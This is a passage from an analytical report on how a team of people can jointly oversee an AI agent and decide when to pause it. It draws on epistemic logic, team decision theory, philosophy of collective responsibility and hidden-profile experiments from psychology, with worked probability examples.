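A theorem in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) shows how general this result is. If someone may take an action only when a certain condition holds, then they may take it only when they know that the condition holds. In Moses's example, a cash machine may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. Alice has enough, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank, so it has to turn her away. If it paid her, it would also pay a customer with an empty account, because it has the same information in both cases. The theorem's only assumption is that whether someone takes the action depends entirely on the information available to them.

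So if the director may pause only when p and q hold, the director must know "p and q" when pausing, however the team arranges its work. Two reliable notices would be enough to provide that knowledge. The theorem also supports the suspicion that Kallestrup's assistant, who publishes only when both results have arrived, must know what the research team knows.

Under the theorem, the only solution is to change who holds the power. Suppose the organisation replaces the director's pause button with two switches, one for the engineer and one for the liaison, and the agent pauses only when both are on. Naumov and Tao's models include voting rules like this, where the system takes a default course unless two people agree to change it. The engineer turns on one switch whenever p holds, and the liaison turns on the other whenever q holds. These are uniform strategies, and together they pause the agent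 in exactly the right situation. Each person's action now has only one condition, so nobody has to know "p and q". Like the doctors in the simple version, the engineer and the liaison each have all the information their own action requires.

This seems to be the clearest case of people jointly meeting conditions that none of them meets alone. But the arrangement is rather rigid, because whoever designed the switches had to foresee that p and q are dangerous together, and nobody can notice when the combination happens to be harmless. Most organisations will probably keep a director and rely on messages.

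### Seeing that a message matters

If the three colleagues can send messages, each can have a part they know how to carry out. Under the plan of agreed notices, the director pauses once both notices have arrived. This plan is uniform because the engineer can tell whether p holds and the liaison can tell whether q holds. But it works only if the engineer knows that reporting p is part of the plan, or can work out that p is worth reporting.

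An onlooker who sees the whole danger can more easily work out how others can avoid it. At the junction, the third car has enough information to determine how the other vehicles can avoid a crash, which Naumov and Tao call second-order know-how. In *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Tao (2019) apply the idea to a 1969 case in which Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, killed Tatiana Tarasoff after telling a university psychiatrist that he intended to. In their model, her parents could have saved her by taking her away at the right time, but they didn't know when that was. The university could estimate when Poddar was most dangerous, so it knew how the parents could prevent the death. The California Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a therapist whose patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, which may include a warning.

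The engineer is in a worse position than the university was. The engineer knows p but not q, and so can't tell whether the director should pause. Neither can the liaison. Only the two of them together know which choice would be right for the director, so neither can reason, as the psychiatrist could, that the director needs to hear about a danger. The engineer has to see that p might point to a danger when combined with another fact. That takes some idea of what the other fact would be, or at least an agreed rule that such writes are always worth reporting.

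### What lost reports cost

Even a good plan can fail if messages go missing. How much this matters depends on how much harm a mistaken pause would do, as a small calculation can show. The economic theory of teams deals with such problems. Radner (2018) describes a team as a group of decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may have different information. The theory is used to find the best decision rules, given who knows what and who decides what.

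Suppose p and q are independent, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.3. The chance that both hold is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. If both hold and nobody pauses the agent, the harm is a loss of 100. A needed pause prevents all of that harm and causes no other loss. A needless pause causes a loss of 50 in one version of the example and 10 in the other.

With no reports at all, the director can only pause always or never:

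- Never pausing has an expected loss of 0.06 × 100 = 6.
- Always pausing has an expected loss of 0.94 × 50 = 47, or 0.94 × 10 = 9.4 if needless pauses are cheap.

Never pausing is better in both versions. The director loses 6 on average, although the team as a whole has enough information to lose nothing.

Now suppose that the engineer always reports whether p holds, the liaison always reports whether q holds, and each report arrives with probability 0.9. The reports are truthful, and the loss of one has no bearing on the loss of the other or on what they contain. Because the colleagues report in every case, the director can tell when a report is missing. If both arrive, the director makes no mistake. If one arrives and it is reassuring ("p is false", say), the director can safely let the agent run. That leaves three cases in which the director has to decide under uncertainty:

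| What reaches the director | Probability | Expected loss if the agent runs on | Expected loss from pausing, at 50 | Expected loss from pausing, at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "p holds", nothing from the liaison | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.018 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 0.7 × 50 = 35 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
| "q holds", nothing from the engineer | 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.027 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 0.8 × 50 = 40 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
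| Nothing from either | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.06 × 100 = 6 | 0.94 × 50 = 47 | 0.94 × 10 = 9.4 |

When a needless pause costs 50, letting the agent run has the lower expected loss in every row. The director is right to wait for both reports, and the overall loss is

0.018 × 30 + 0.027 × 20 + 0.01 × 6 = 0.54 + 0.54 + 0.06 = 1.14.

A more direct calculation gives the same figure. Both reports arrive with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the director misses 19% of the cases that call for a pause, and 0.19 × 6 = 1.14.

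When a needless pause costs 10, the director should pause on a single alarming report if the other is missing, and let the agent run only if both are missing. The loss becomes

0.018 × 7 + 0.027 × 8 + 0.01 × 6 = 0.126 + 0.216 + 0.06 = 0.402.

When pauses do little harm, the loss falls from 1.14 to about 0.40, even if the reports don't improve. To get the same result while still waiting for both reports, the team would have to raise the chance that each one arrives from 0.9 to about 0.966, losing roughly one report in thirty instead of one in ten. Making pauses less harmful may often be easier, and such a pause also gives the director time to ask for the missing report.

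Pausing on a single alarming report can be worthwhile even if a needless pause causes a loss greater than 10. If the director has only the report "p holds", pausing is worthwhile when that loss is below about 43, since 0.7 × 43 is about 30. With only "q holds", the limit is 25. The limit is higher for "p holds" because q is more likely than p, so the engineer's alarming report is the better reason to suspect danger when the other report is missing.

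### What silence means

This gain depends on the colleagues reporting in every case. Suppose they stay silent when there is nothing alarming, as in the simpler plan of sending a notice only if p or q holds. If the director hears "p holds" and nothing from the liaison, the liaison's notice may have been lost, but it is much more likely that q is false. The probability of q is now

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) = 0.03 / 0.73 ≈ 0.04.

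Letting the agent run has an expected loss of about 4, while pausing it has an expected loss of about 9.6, even when a needless pause has a loss of 10. The same holds with the roles reversed. The director should therefore wait for both notices, which brings the loss back up to 1.14. Low-loss pauses are useful here because of routine messages that all is well.

The director also has to know which of the two plans the colleagues are following. A director who believes that the liaison reports everything will treat silence as a lost report, while one who believes that the liaison reports only problems will treat it as good news. If the director is wrong about the plan, the team loses more than it has to, even though every message that arrives is true. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) makes a similar point with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in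 which players have incomplete information. A player who knows a partner's strategy can learn something new from the partner's move. In the situation the paper studies, the partner can safely make that move only if they know that the player knows the strategy.

The result also depends on reports going missing independently. Suppose instead that both travel through the same system, so that both arrive with probability 0.9 and otherwise neither does. If neither arrives, the director does best to let the agent run, whether the loss from a needless pause is 50 or 10, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 in both versions. When a needless pause means a loss of 50, the shared system does better than separate channels (0.6 against 1.14), because the director needs both reports. When the loss is only 10, separate channels do better (0.40 against 0.6), because one alarming report is enough to act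 on.

The assumption that members report truthfully is perhaps the least safe, even when they all want the same thing. Blanes i Vidal and Möller, in *Decision Making and Implementation in Teams*, model a team that must choose a project and then work hard on it. Members worry about one another's motivation, so they withhold information against the project the team initially preferred. The team may then choose that project even when every member privately knows that another is better. An engineer who fears that bad news will demoralise the people building the agent has a similar reason to keep quiet about p.

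If the engineer held back half of the reports that p holds, such a report would reach the director with probability 0.45 instead of 0.9. A director who went on waiting for both reports would then lose 6 × (1 − 0.45 × 0.9) = 3.57 on average, about three times as much as before. A director who knew about the habit could do better by treating the engineer's silence as a warning. Given that silence, the probability of p would be

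(0.2 × 0.55) / (0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.11 / 0.19 ≈ 0.58,

nearly three times what it was to begin with. If the liaison had reported that q holds, the director should then pause the agent even at a cost of 50.

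## Can a team be a responsible overseer when no member is?

Sterz and colleagues hold that effective overseers are morally responsible for what happens and have fitting intentions. For the engineer, the liaison and the director to be an effective overseer together, the team apparently has to be capable of both. Philosophers disagree about whether groups are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility*, one of the main concerns of recent work is whether groups must meet the same strict conditions of responsibility as individuals, and much of the controversy is about intention.

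### Groups that are organised to decide

The philosopher Peter French argued from the late 1970s that a corporation can be morally responsible in its own right. A corporation has an organisation chart and rules that settle whose decisions count as the corporation's. These combine what individual employees think and do into corporate decisions, made for corporate reasons.

Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the idea in *Group Agency* (2011). A group agent, such as a company or a court, is organised so that it forms judgments and acts on them as one body. List and Pettit think a group agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and assess the options, and has the control to choose between them. Understanding the options is close to epistemic access, and control covers much of causal power and self-control.

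Having the same employer is not enough to make the three colleagues a group agent. They might become one if they had a procedure for deciding together when to pause the AI agent, but a good procedure is surprisingly hard to find.

### Voting on whether to pause

Suppose the organisation turns the three colleagues into a panel that decides by majority vote. Each now has an opinion on both facts. The engineer has seen the agent writing to the database but wrongly thinks it is a test copy. The liaison knows the database is live but wrongly thinks the agent only reads from it. The director believes both facts. All three accept the rule that they should pause the agent if and only if p and q both hold.

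| | Is the agent writing to the database (p)? | Is the database live (q)? | Pause the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes | No | No |
| Liaison | No | Yes | No |
| Director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each member's answers are consistent, the panel accepts p, q and the rule by majority vote but rejects what follows from them. This is called the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure, majority or otherwise, can treat all members alike, settle every question in the same way using only the votes on that question, and still give complete and consistent answers whatever the members believe.

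The dilemma matters for self-control because the panel's decision depends on which question comes to a vote, even though each member can reach a decision and carry it out. The panel pauses the agent if members vote on p and q and then apply the rule, but lets it run if they vote directly on pausing. If they vote on all three questions, the results contradict each other, so the panel needs to settle in advance which votes count.

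List and Pettit see this as a reason to say that a group can have a mind of its own. If the panel votes on the two facts, it decides to pause the agent even though two of its three members think it shouldn't. The director, who has to carry out the decision, agrees with it here. But if the director and the engineer swapped opinions, the director would have to pause an agent they considered harmless. If the director would refuse, the team lacks self-control, however good its voting procedure is.

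The procedure also affects how often the panel is right. Suppose each member judges each fact correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others and of the other fact. When p and q both hold:

- If the panel votes on the facts, the majority is right about each one with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, so the panel pauses the agent with probability 0.896² ≈ 0.80.
- If the panel votes on pausing, each member is in favour with probability 0.8² = 0.64, so the majority is in favour with probability 0.64³ + 3 × 0.64² × 0.36 ≈ 0.70.

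The difference of 0.10 is the probability that the panel faces the dilemma in this situation. Voting on the facts catches more dangers but also causes more needless pauses. When p holds and q does not, the probability of a needless pause is about 0.09 if the panel votes on the facts and about 0.07 if it votes on pausing.

A team of specialists can do better than either. If the engineer is right about p with probability 0.95, the liaison is equally reliable about q, and the team lets each of them settle their own question, it pauses the agent with probability 0.95² ≈ 0.90 when both facts hold and 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05 when only p does. But nobody can outvote an engineer who is wrong or says nothing.

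### Whose intentions have to be fitting

A group agent might have fitting intentions because its official purpose is to reduce risk and its procedures serve that purpose. Philosophers who don't believe in group agents can say that the team's members share an intention. According to *From Individual to Collective Responsibility* (Ludwig, 2019), people share an intention to do something if each intends to contribute under a plan that they will all have in mind when they act. If two people each plan to trick the other into helping lift a bench, they may well lift it together, but they don't share an intention to lift it.

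On either view, a single member can spoil the result. When a team pools its knowledge, a member who knows p makes up for colleagues who don't, but one member's good intentions don't make up for another's bad ones. Suppose the director waits for notices from both the engineer and the liaison, and the liaison wants the project to fail and keeps quiet about q. The agent will then go on corrupting records, however much the engineer and the director want to prevent damage. A well-meaning liaison who kept quiet for fear of wasting the director's time would cause the same harm.

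So everyone whose contribution the plan needs must intend to make it and have the self-control to follow through. The weak test from the start of the report requires only that some member have fitting intentions, which isn't enough here. If each of the three colleagues does their part with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the probability that all three do is only about 0.86. If the engineer and the liaison could each pause the agent alone, one well-meaning person would be enough to prevent damage, but one ill-meaning person could stop useful work at any time.

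### Two scientists with half a warning each

Many teams have no formal procedure for making decisions, and the three colleagues began without one. In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held asked whether even a random collection of people, such as bystanders, can be responsible for failing to act. *How We Fail to Know* (Schwenkenbecher, 2021) quotes her answer that the group may be responsible if a reasonable person would find it obvious what the group should do and the result would clearly be good. If it isn't obvious, the group may still be responsible for not organising itself to decide what to do.

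By this standard, the three colleagues are probably not responsible for failing to pause the agent, since none of them could tell that they should. They may be responsible for never agreeing on how to share what they knew. Michael Doan, another philosopher, objects that standards like Held's let groups use uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing. People usually have to work out together what to do, so their responsibility must begin before the answer is clear. Schwenkenbecher similarly argues that we have obligations about what other people know as well as about what we know ourselves. If two passers-by could save a drowning child only by working together, it would be strange for one to say she did nothing because she thought the other hadn't noticed the child.

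A case called Outbreak, from de Haan's *Collective culpable ignorance* (2021), is closer to the three-person example. John and Eve belong to a think-tank meant to protect the world from three diseases, X, Y and Z. John proves that virus X mutates into a deadly and highly contagious hybrid under very specific circumstances. Eve proves that Y and Z are producing exactly these circumstances in a certain environment. Together, these findings imply that an outbreak there is imminent. The think-tank expects its members to share relevant findings with one another and keep them confidential. John and Eve both know this, but neither mentions their finding at several meetings because each fears that someone will steal the idea and publish first. The outbreak, which the two could have prevented, kills hundreds of people.

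The argument about who is to blame uses two principles:

- People are to blame for something they did in ignorance only if they are to blame for the ignorance.
- People are to blame for their ignorance if and only if it was reasonable to expect them to avoid or remedy it.

John can say that he had no way of knowing about the outbreak, because only Eve knew the other half and she kept it to herself. Eve can say the same about John. Each did something wrong, and each one's wrongdoing gives the other an excuse. By the two principles, neither is individually to blame for not knowing about the outbreak or for failing to prevent it.

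The excuse doesn't work for John and Eve together, because between them they had both facts, many chances to exchange them and a fairly easy conclusion to draw. In de Haan's view, they are therefore culpable together although neither is culpable alone, much as people can surround a building although no one person surrounds it. They don't have to be a group agent to be culpable together. They are two members of a larger organisation and have no decision procedure of their own.

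Each of them individually did wrong by breaking a "duty of exchange", a duty to share potentially relevant information when an important moral goal depends on it. In another version of the case, John and Eve are supposed to follow other people's research, and both are too lazy to read the studies that contain the two facts. In that version they break a duty to inform themselves, but they have the same excuses.

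De Haan doesn't blame the think-tank, since it had the right rules and couldn't respond to a failure it had no way of seeing. This seems a little generous. Researchers' fear of losing credit for their ideas is well known, and the think-tank could have asked for their findings instead of relying on them to volunteer.

John and Eve knew that they ought to share their findings, but the engineer may have seen only an ordinary database write. If nobody had told the engineer that such writes could matter, keeping quiet probably did not break a duty of exchange. The engineer and the liaison might then be blameless both individually and together, and only whoever set up the team could be to blame for the corrupted records.

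### Blaming each person only for keeping quiet

An individualist can reply that John and Eve are each to blame, perhaps severely, for withholding their findings, and that there is nothing else to blame anyone for. De Haan answers that this confuses how much they are to blame with what they are to blame for. Keeping a finding secret is a different wrong from failing to prevent hundreds of deaths, so even if we blame John and Eve harshly for their secrecy, we haven't yet blamed anyone for failing to prevent the deaths.

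The suggestion that John is to blame for Eve's ignorance, and Eve for John's, is also hard to defend. A coach who never taught a young baseball player a rule is to blame if the player doesn't know it. But the coach could have cured the player's ignorance by explaining the rule, whereas Eve might have failed to draw the right conclusion even if John had told her what he knew. John's silence may have contributed to her ignorance, but that isn't enough to make him to blame for it. If it were, a secretary who forgot to book a laboratory would be to blame for a scientist's not knowing the cure for a disease.

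This reply isn't convincing when there are only two scientists. Eve already had her half of the warning, so John could have completed it for her just by speaking up. De Haan argues that the pair should have known about the outbreak, saying that the conclusion was not too difficult to draw, and can't then rely much on the possibility that Eve would have missed it. A footnote offers a better version with three scientists, each holding one of three necessary facts. If two of them keep quiet, the third can't complete the warning for anyone by speaking up.

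Whether an individual is to blame for what the team didn't know may depend on who reports to whom. In the three-person example, if the engineer can talk to the liaison, one message is enough for one person to know both facts, and the engineer looks individually to blame for the liaison's ignorance. If both report only to the director, neither report is enough on its own, as in the case of the three scientists.

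Ludwig argues that a group can't be responsible in a way that its members are not, because blaming the group would then give nobody a reason to behave differently. All of the group's responsibility must fall on its members, but each member can bear full blame rather than a small share. If ten men beat someone to death together, and each lands an equal number of equally hard blows, each is fully responsible for the death. If the blame were split among them, they could reduce each man's share to almost nothing by recruiting a larger gang.

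But the gang meant to kill, and its members knew what they were doing together. Ludwig extends the argument to harms that people foresee but don't intend, but John and Eve neither intended nor foresaw the outbreak. The chapter also leaves out institutional roles, authority and delegation for lack of space, which are largely what an oversight team consists of.

The worry that collective blame changes nothing applies less to John and Eve's case than to group agents, because John and Eve each have an individual duty to exchange information. Both sides can say that the engineer and the liaison should report what they know, but they disagree about what the two are responsible for if they fail to report it.

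### When nobody could have guaranteed a better outcome

Government decisions often involve so many officials that it is hard to say who is responsible for them. The political scientist Dennis Thompson named this the "problem of many hands" in 1980. Logicians have studied a precise version of it. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, count someone as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, they had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever everyone else did. Where people lack information, they must also have known which strategy would do this. If Bob has to draw one of two straws without seeing which is longer, he isn't responsible for drawing the wrong one.

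On this definition, the American procedure for launching Minuteman II nuclear missiles has responsibility gaps. The president must give the order, and two officers must then turn their keys at the same time. The keys are 12 feet apart, so one officer can't turn both. If the missiles launch, the president and both officers are responsible, because any of them could have prevented it. If the president gives the order and one officer doesn't turn the key, nobody is responsible for the failure to launch, not even the officer who refused, because neither officer could have guaranteed a launch.

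The same is true even of the two switches, which pause the AI agent only if the engineer and the liaison each turn one on. Suppose they must act at the same moment, both facts hold, and the engineer leaves their switch off. The agent damages the records, and neither person is responsible because neither could have guaranteed a pause.

Having people decide one after the other helps only partly. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, discuss US states where a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if first a board and then the governor support it. If the board says yes and the governor says no, the governor is responsible for the execution. But if the board says no, the governor can't overrule it, and the board couldn't have guaranteed clemency by saying yes. Nobody is then responsible, even if the prisoner later turns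 out to have been innocent.

Many people would say that a board which refused clemency to an innocent prisoner bears some responsibility, and some definitions of responsibility support this view. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, describe one under which whoever removed the last chance of a good outcome is responsible, as the board did. Under another, people are responsible if they didn't do the best they could. By this standard, three people who vote unanimously to kill a cat would all be responsible for its death, although no single vote could have saved it. The engineer who left the switch off would also be responsible.

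Whether the director is responsible also depends on what counts as a bad outcome. If only damage counts, the director is responsible for it, because always pausing the agent would have prevented it. If needless pauses count too, the director knows of no strategy that avoids both, and there is a responsibility gap. An organisation that tells its director to keep the agent running unless there is a good reason to pause it, and then blames the director for the damage, is in effect changing what counts as a bad outcome afterwards.

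Naumov and Tao prove that gaps are hard to avoid. Their theorem covers procedures for deciding between two outcomes, where everyone involved knows what has happened so far. Such a procedure has no gap if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that, however events unfold, one person can at some point settle the decision either way. In one example, a dean can decide alone or hand the decision to a committee of three, which votes in secret. The dean is responsible for every outcome, including those the committee chooses, and no committee member is responsible for any. The theorem fails for decisions with three possible outcomes, and only weaker versions of it hold when people have incomplete information.

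### Several people who could each prevent the harm

A designer can also start from the amount of responsibility an organisation wants and arrange the decisions to provide it. Mohsen and Naumov show how this works with three factories and three lakes. Factory 1 must dump its waste in lake A or B, factory 2 in B or C, and factory 3 in A or C. The harm to avoid is the death of fish in any lake, which happens if two factories choose the same one.

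If the factories choose at the same time, none of them can guarantee that all the fish survive, so none is ever responsible. If they choose in order, and factory 1 picks A and factory 2 picks B, factory 3 can save the fish by picking C, and is responsible if it picks A. But if factory 1 picks A and factory 2 picks C, fish will die whatever factory 3 does. Factory 2 isn't responsible either, because factory 3 could still have killed fish if factory 2 had chosen B. Putting one company in charge of factories 2 and 3 closes this gap in responsibility, but putting one company in charge of factories 1 and 2 doesn't. A company that controls factories 2 and 3 can always send their waste to the two lakes that factory 1 didn't use, so it is responsible whenever fish die.

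A procedure provides peer k-oversight if at least k decision-makers are responsible for each possible harmful outcome. One-oversight means there is no gap. Two-oversight protects against one careless or malicious decision-maker, because another could still have prevented the harm.

Mohsen and Naumov illustrate two-oversight with six factories that choose in order where to dump their waste. Four factories can reach each lake, and fish die only if all four dump there. Suppose one AI agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three. Either agent can prevent the harm by sending one load to each lake. The other agent can then add at most two loads to any lake, so no lake receives more than three. If fish die, both agents are therefore responsible.

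Their main theorem is that if any division of the decisions provides k-oversight, some division among only k decision-makers does too. The proof gives every stage of the process a number, with 0 for harm. The number starts at k or higher and can fall by at most one at each step, and every decision includes a choice that doesn't lower it. One person makes all the decisions at stages numbered 1, another makes those at stages numbered 2, and so on up to k. To reach 0, the process must pass through every number from k down to 1, and each person can refuse to let it fall below their own number. So each of the k people could have prevented the harm alone. An efficient algorithm can find such an arrangement or show that none exists.

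Peer k-oversight requires k people who could each prevent the harm without help from the others, whereas members of a team that meets the conditions jointly, like the engineer and the liaison, need each other. The definition can be applied to these two in three arrangements. The table shows how many people are certain to be responsible for each kind of mistake, assuming the engineer acts first and the liaison can see what the engineer did. It leaves aside what they know about p and q.

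| Who can pause the agent | Responsible for a missed pause | Responsible for a needless pause |
|---|---|---|
| The director alone | 1 | 1 |
| The engineer and the liaison, only together | 0 | 2 |
| The engineer or the liaison, each alone | 2 | 0 |

Requiring both switches lets either person prevent a needless pause, but may leave nobody responsible for a missed one. Letting either person pause the agent does the reverse, and is better if damage is much worse than interrupted work. But the engineer would then have to pause on p alone or ask about q first, so the organisation would have to accept more needless pauses or more questions.

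### Dividing responsibility into shares

*The Accountability Horizon*, by Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), contains a theorem about groups of people and AI systems that influence one another. It concerns schemes that give each member of the group a share of the responsibility for an outcome. Such a scheme should satisfy four axioms:

1. Attributability: only those who had a causal effect on the outcome get a share.
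2. Foreseeability: nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
3. Non-vacuity: at least one share is larger than some fixed minimum.
4. Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to loops that contain both people and AI systems. For example, the AI agent writes logs, the engineer reads them and reports to the director, and the director's decisions influence what the agent does next. An AI system's autonomy is the product of two fractions. The first measures how often it acts in ways its human supervisor would not approve, and the second measures how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Λ is the lowest autonomy of any AI system in such a loop, and n is the number of members in the smallest loop.

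In the model, some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, and no member can foresee them with a probability above 1 − Λ. Attributability rules out a share for anyone outside the loop, and foreseeability limits each member's share to 1 − Λ. The shares therefore add up to at most n(1 − Λ). Completeness requires them to add up to 1, which is impossible if

Λ > 1 − 1/n.

With three members, the limit is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, each member's share of the responsibility is at most 0.3, so the shares add up to at most 0.9 and at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. In a worked example of a hospital system, Λ is 0.175, far below the limit. The theorem doesn't apply when people review an AI system's output and the system doesn't react to their reviews.

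The problem seems to come from judging each member separately. According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, pooling what the members know raises the limit but does not remove it. They write that the impossibility disappears entirely if attributability becomes collective, so that the group as a whole must have had a causal effect but each person with a share need not have.

Changing attributability alone doesn't seem to be enough. People outside the loop could then receive a share of responsibility, but foreseeability would still limit that share to zero, because the model assumes that people who had no effect on an outcome couldn't have foreseen it. Elsewhere in the paper, Tibebu and Shemtaga show how to assign all the responsibility above the limit. They name a human overseer who had no effect on the outcome, and they acknowledge that this violates both attributability and foreseeability. So both axioms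 apparently have to be relaxed, and someone has to answer for an outcome they didn't influence and couldn't have foreseen.

Responsibility may also not come in shares that add up to 1. If each of the ten gang members is fully responsible for the death, the total is 10. Baum and colleagues likewise allow more than one party to be fully responsible for the same harm. If they are right, the theorem limits what an organisation can do by dividing responsibility, but it doesn't show that nobody is responsible.

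### Does blame show that the team was an effective overseer?

Even if John and Eve are together to blame for failing to prevent the outbreak, they jointly lacked something an overseer needs besides fitting intentions. On the account of Sterz and colleagues, responsibility requires epistemic access, and neither John nor Eve knew that an outbreak was imminent. They had only distributed knowledge of it, which isn't enough. They would be to blame because they could easily have found out.

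Individuals can be in this position too. A doctor who misreads a patient's chart may prescribe a drug to which the patient has a fatal allergy. The doctor was not an effective safeguard against the death, because they didn't know about the allergy when they prescribed the drug. But they are to blame for it, because they could have read the chart properly earlier. Similarly, John and Eve could have become effective overseers at any of several meetings, but did not.

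A team can also be ineffective without being to blame. If the engineer had no reason to think that p mattered, the three colleagues may have done nothing wrong, but the AI agent will corrupt as many records as if the engineer had kept quiet out of selfishness. And a team can be effective even though nobody would be responsible if it failed. If the engineer and the liaison always turn on their switches at the right time, they prevent the damage, although neither could have guaranteed a pause alone.

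## Do teams in experiments bring together what members know separately?

Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested whether people in the position of the engineer and the liaison share what they know, and whether their colleagues use it. The usual test is a hidden profile, a task in which members can find the best answer only by combining facts that each of them alone knows.

### Facts that point the wrong way

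*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) explains the idea with an example in which three people must choose between options A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, and all are equally convincing.

| Member | Facts for A | Facts for B | What looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| Y | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
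| Z | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| All three together | a1 to a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | A, by 7 to 4 |

The group has distributed knowledge that more facts favour A, but each member has reason to prefer B. The three colleagues could easily be in the same position. If they all know that the AI agent's work is urgent and that the agent has caused no trouble for months, they would start any discussion in favour of letting it run, and only p and q together would count against that.

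In the experiment, 228 psychology students met in groups of four to choose one of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. The remaining facts about the candidates were neutral. In 18 groups, every member read all the facts. In the others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, along with a flattering description of B or C. The four members still had every fact between them, and they were warned in the instructions that their information might differ.

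Candidate A won in 83% of the fully informed groups but in only 18% of the 38 groups with split facts that reached a decision. Discussion did little to correct the bias. In the groups whose descriptions all favoured B, support for B rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% afterwards. Seven groups with split facts chose A, but each included at least two members who preferred A from the start, so there is little sign that they chose A by pooling facts.

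A third of the fully informed students initially preferred someone else, so the best candidate may have been a matter of taste. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes therefore gave each characteristic a fixed value and paid people for choosing the best option. Their groups still chose it less often than they would have by guessing.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were split among members than when every member had all of them, according to a summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in the same meta-analysis, decision quality had a correlation of 0.56 with the extent to which a group pooled its unshared facts, but only 0.25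 with how far the discussion concentrated on them. So it seems to matter more that each fact comes up at all than that the group dwells on it, although correlations can't prove this. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, similarly found that only the amount of unshared information discussed affected how well groups of three chose between two professors.

### Why facts stay with the people who hold them

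Stasser and Titus offer a partly statistical explanation. If n members know a fact and each mentions it with probability m, independently of the others, the fact comes up with probability

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

Suppose m is 0.4. A fact that all four members know then comes up with probability 1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.87, but a fact that only one member knows comes up with probability 0.4. If a decision depends on two such facts, as it does for the three colleagues, both come up with probability 0.16. Members also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer, which lowers m further for facts that could change the group's mind. Groups also repeat the facts that everyone knows, and *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* attributes part of the problem to people's failure to allow for this repetition.

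A group may still reach the wrong answer after its members share every fact. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people misleading information about job applicants, then had them read a record of a group discussion that included all the facts. Most readers still missed the right answer because they judged the new facts by how well they fitted their existing preference. Nicholson and colleagues cite an estimate by Faulmüller and others that almost half of all groups would fail for this reason even after a complete exchange.

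Hearing other people's preferences makes this worse. In an experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, which Nicholson and colleagues also describe, 61% of participants solved a hidden profile if they learned nothing about their fellow members' preferences, but only 28% did if they first saw invented preferences. Among groups that met face to face, 40% succeeded when they exchanged facts before preferences and 7% when they did the reverse. Yet 14 of the 17 groups whose conversations Nicholson and colleagues analysed began by asking each member to name a choice.

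Those conversations also show people hiding their surprise. The paper's title comes from a student who had nodded along while others mentioned facts that weren't on her sheet. Another member then admitted to doing the same. In about 30% of the groups, no one acknowledged during the first discussion that someone had brought up something new. In an oversight team, a liaison who nods when the engineer mentions an odd database write may leave the engineer thinking everyone has already taken it into account.

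Differences in rank can't explain these failures, since the groups had no leaders and all the members were students. In a workplace, rank could be a further obstacle, because the engineer might have to contradict a director who wants the agent to keep running.

### Telling everyone who knows what

The idea of transactive memory suggests that groups should do better if members know whom to ask. Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995), in *Expert Roles and Information Exchange during Discussion*, tested this with a murder mystery. Groups of three had all the clues between them, but each member's version of the story left out some of the important ones. When the researchers told everyone which member knew more about which suspect, groups mentioned more of the unshared clues and were more likely to find the culprit. Telling each member privately that they would know more about a certain suspect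 didn't help.

People who know that they are the expert may still say too little if their colleagues don't know it. Researchers writing for Social Science Space varied how many members of a group knew who the expert was. Groups discussed unshared facts much more thoroughly when a majority knew than when half or fewer did. Telling only the director that the engineer reads the logs may not be enough, and the liaison should probably hear it too.

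Dividing a group into a decision-maker and advisers may also direct attention to unshared facts, according to the National Communication Association's *Why Can't Groups Focus on New Information?* (2009). The three colleagues already have roughly this structure. But in a study that Nicholson and colleagues cite, making a group answer to an outside audience improved neither its exchange of facts nor its decisions. Adding an auditor to a badly informed team therefore probably won't make its members start pooling what they know.

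Groups can also appoint someone to argue against the favoured option. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with such a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but had more personal conflict. The benefit may be smaller when the facts are harder to uncover.

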